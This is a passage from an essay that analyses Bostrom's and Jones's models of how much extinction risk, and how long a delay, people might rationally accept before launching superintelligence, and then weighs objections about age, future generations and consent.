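More generally, if life after success would be k times as good for someone as the life she can now expect, the gamble is in her interest when the risk of death is below 1 − 1/k. Bostrom gets 97% by setting k at 35, which assumes that the last of the 1,400 years is worth as much as the first. He admits that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even with a small bonus for taking the bet. Someone who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 should refuse any risk above 50%, or above 9% if she thought them only 10% better. A gamble can therefore raise everyone's life expectancy without satisfying the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires that it raise everyone's expected well-being.

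Bostrom's later models allow for this with a curve from health economics. On that curve, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, and the limit in the simple case is still about 93%. But researchers presumably fitted the curve to choices about ordinary lifespans, so it is weak evidence about the value of living a thousand years.

Failure could also be worse than death. A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* fears that whoever controls the AI could keep large numbers of people in servitude they can't escape. If failure meant a future as bad for people as 1,400 good years would be good, the limit on acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 49%.

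### Wealth and longer lives

The economist Charles Jones had already compared the benefits of AI with the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024). He first imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year people use it but carries a 1% yearly risk of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore about as bad for people as losing 6% of their consumption, so a 10% gain is worth the risk. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches ten.

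How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, they should use it for 40 years, which would raise their consumption 55-fold and carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a standard measure of risk aversion at 2 instead of 1, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, they should not start in either case.

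Jones then considers a single risk that people take at the outset. With risk aversion at 2, they should accept at most a 4.9% risk of extinction for growth of 10% a year, and at most 7.1% even for infinite consumption. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for an average of 200 years instead of 100, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. In this model, extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones's results suggest that the case for running a large risk depends mainly on longer lives. Comfortable people should risk very little just to become richer, although Jones observes that the poor have more reason to gamble.

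### When to launch

If researchers can make superintelligence safer, people may do better to delay launching it than to launch now or never, though some of them will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, if safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year would lower it by less than two percentage points, while each person would have about a 2.5% chance of dying during the year. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is eight months, and if it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. The best delay is shorter when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and it can also be shorter when progress is very slow, because there is little to gain by waiting.

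Discounting future years usually makes waiting more attractive, because it reduces the value of the centuries people hope to gain. A discount of 3% a year lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years. But if life after success would be much better as well as longer, impatient people have a reason to hurry.

Bostrom also expects progress on safety to be fastest just after developers have built the system and can test it, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 he corrected a coding error that had hidden some cases in which pausing was best.

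According to Bostrom, giving priority to the worse off makes the best launch date earlier, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. This is plausible if we judge by people's prospects, but a prioritarian who judges by how whole lives turn out could be more cautious, since a failed launch would leave a 20-year-old with only 20 years of life and an 80-year-old with 80. Bostrom agrees that a related view, on which a life of about seventy years is already full, would postpone the launch considerably. He rejects that view because he thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age only due to illness, loneliness and similar problems, which superintelligence might cure.

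### The old and the young

The 40-year figure is an average, and a gamble that is good for the average person may be bad for some people. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to people with different numbers of years left. The second and third columns give the highest risk at which launching now is better for them than never launching. The last two give the best delay for them if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

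| Years left | Highest risk, no discount | Highest risk, 3% discount | Best delay, no discount | Best delay, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.6% | 84% | None | None |
| 40 | 97.1% | 44% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 60 | 95.7% | 34% | 12.7 years | 14.8 years |

Without discounting, launching at a risk of 90%, for example, is better for all three than never launching. With a 3% discount, a 40% risk is worth running for the average person but not for someone with 60 years left. The gamble is then better on average but not for everyone, so the ex ante Pareto principle does not support it.

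People disagree much more about the date. Someone expected to live six more years does best if the launch happens today, while someone expected to live 60 more would rather wait almost 13 years, by which time the first person has only about a 12% chance of being alive. No date is best for both of them, so we can't use the principle to choose when to launch, even where it implies that launching at some point is better than never launching.

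Comparing individual complaints, as Frick does, favours the older person here. If the launch happens today, each person can expect 700 years. If everyone waits 12.7 years, the older person can expect about 150 and the younger one about 1,000. The older person therefore loses about 550 expected years by waiting, while the younger one loses about 300 if the launch happens today. With a 3% discount, the two complaints are nearly equal.

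But Bostrom's formulas probably overstate how dangerous waiting is for the young, because they spread each person's risk of death evenly over the years. This gives someone with 60 years left a 1.7% chance of dying in the next year. A healthy 20-year-old's real chance is about 0.07%, which is the rate Bostrom hopes superintelligence will give everyone. If her risk stayed at that level for 20 years, she would have a 1.4% chance of dying during the wait, while the risk from launching would fall from 50% to 6%. She therefore has good reason to want a longer delay than the one in the table.

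The calculations also assume that everyone benefits if the launch succeeds. Bostrom acknowledges that the country leading the development of AI might gain more than others, but he leaves such questions out. Suppose that only one person in ten would receive the long life and the other nine would keep their 40 years. The average after success would be 176 years, and launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77%. If nobody could tell who would be treated, launching would raise each person's own life expectancy too. But people who knew they could never afford the treatment would face the risk of death with no chance of a longer life.

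### Children and the survival of humanity

A grandmother with six years left might refuse an 84% risk because she does not want her grandchildren to die. Bostrom agrees that such concern would lead many old people to prefer a later launch, but notes that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, which gives them reason to prefer an earlier one. He thinks these two effects may roughly cancel out.

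This answer considers only people now alive. Jan Kulveit objects in the online discussion that people also want the world not to end, and that calculations of life expectancy leave this out. Even a modest concern for humanity's survival can change the launch date a lot. Another commenter reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. They would still expect about 1,000 years of life.

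It is less clear how many people have such a concern. One participant in the discussion cites Schubert and colleagues, who found that people did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it in a straightforward way. Concern for future generations also does not always favour caution. Jones imagines a world where the same number of people are born each year and the average lifespan doubles. Twice as many people are then alive at any time, so a utilitarian who counted all future lives equally would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. Most people who want humanity to continue probably do not reason this way.

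The gamble may be in the grandmother's interest, yet she would not have agreed to it, so her interests and her hypothetical consent can differ. Enoch would give weight to her refusal because it comes from a deep commitment, though it makes no difference to a calculation of her life expectancy.

### Killing 97% to benefit 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says the probability of universal death can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at the launch. An online critic replied with a deal in which 97% of people die now so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. If chance selects the survivors, each person has a 3% chance of 1,400 years, which is an expected 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would expect without a launch. In the simple model, this deal is exactly as good as a 97% risk of extinction, and both are better than never launching. The critic thought almost everyone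 would find the deal horrible. But anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the risk of extinction even worse, since the surviving 3% could have descendants.

Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out the diminishing value of extra years and how the benefits are distributed. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the lottery would leave the survivors far better off than the dead.

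This is a good reply to the charge that Bostrom recommends a 97% risk. But the critic's comparison also applies to less extreme risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 5% a year, Bostrom's basic model favours launching when it is still 32%. Jones notes that his own model likewise treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, and that many people think the two should not count equally.

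The critic's argument fails if what makes the deal horrible is absent from the gamble. The deal may be horrible because somebody kills most of humanity for the benefit of the rest, and the survivors profit from it. In the gamble, nobody profits from anyone else's death. The gamble's fault is instead that it might leave no survivors, and people can object to that without first deciding which of the two is worse.

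### Asking the patient

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument from full information has little force against the launch, because everyone lives or dies together. The absence of consent is a stronger objection. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about it. He suspects that most people would reject the trade outright, and thinks it would be paternalistic to impose it on them on the grounds that they have misunderstood their own interests. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, but doesn't insist on unanimity, since that would amount to a ban.

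Bostrom had answered a similar objection from Kulveit by pointing out that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery and that working out the risks can help her decide. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Both points are fair, but they mean that someone who wants to launch superintelligence cannot use his figures as a substitute for asking for consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation is her best chance, because, as Dworkin would say, her interest in having it is not consent.

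A majority vote would be much better than no vote, but those who voted against would face the same risk of death as everyone else without having consented to it. Surgery avoids this problem because each patient can decide for herself, whereas nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

Those who want to launch soon can point out that people with six years left have not consented to a delay either. A long delay would deprive most of them of their only chance of a longer life. But a delay leaves them with the illness or old age they already face, while a failed launch would kill people who might otherwise have lived for decades. Anyone who thinks killing people is worse than failing to save them will therefore want stronger consent for a launch than for a delay.
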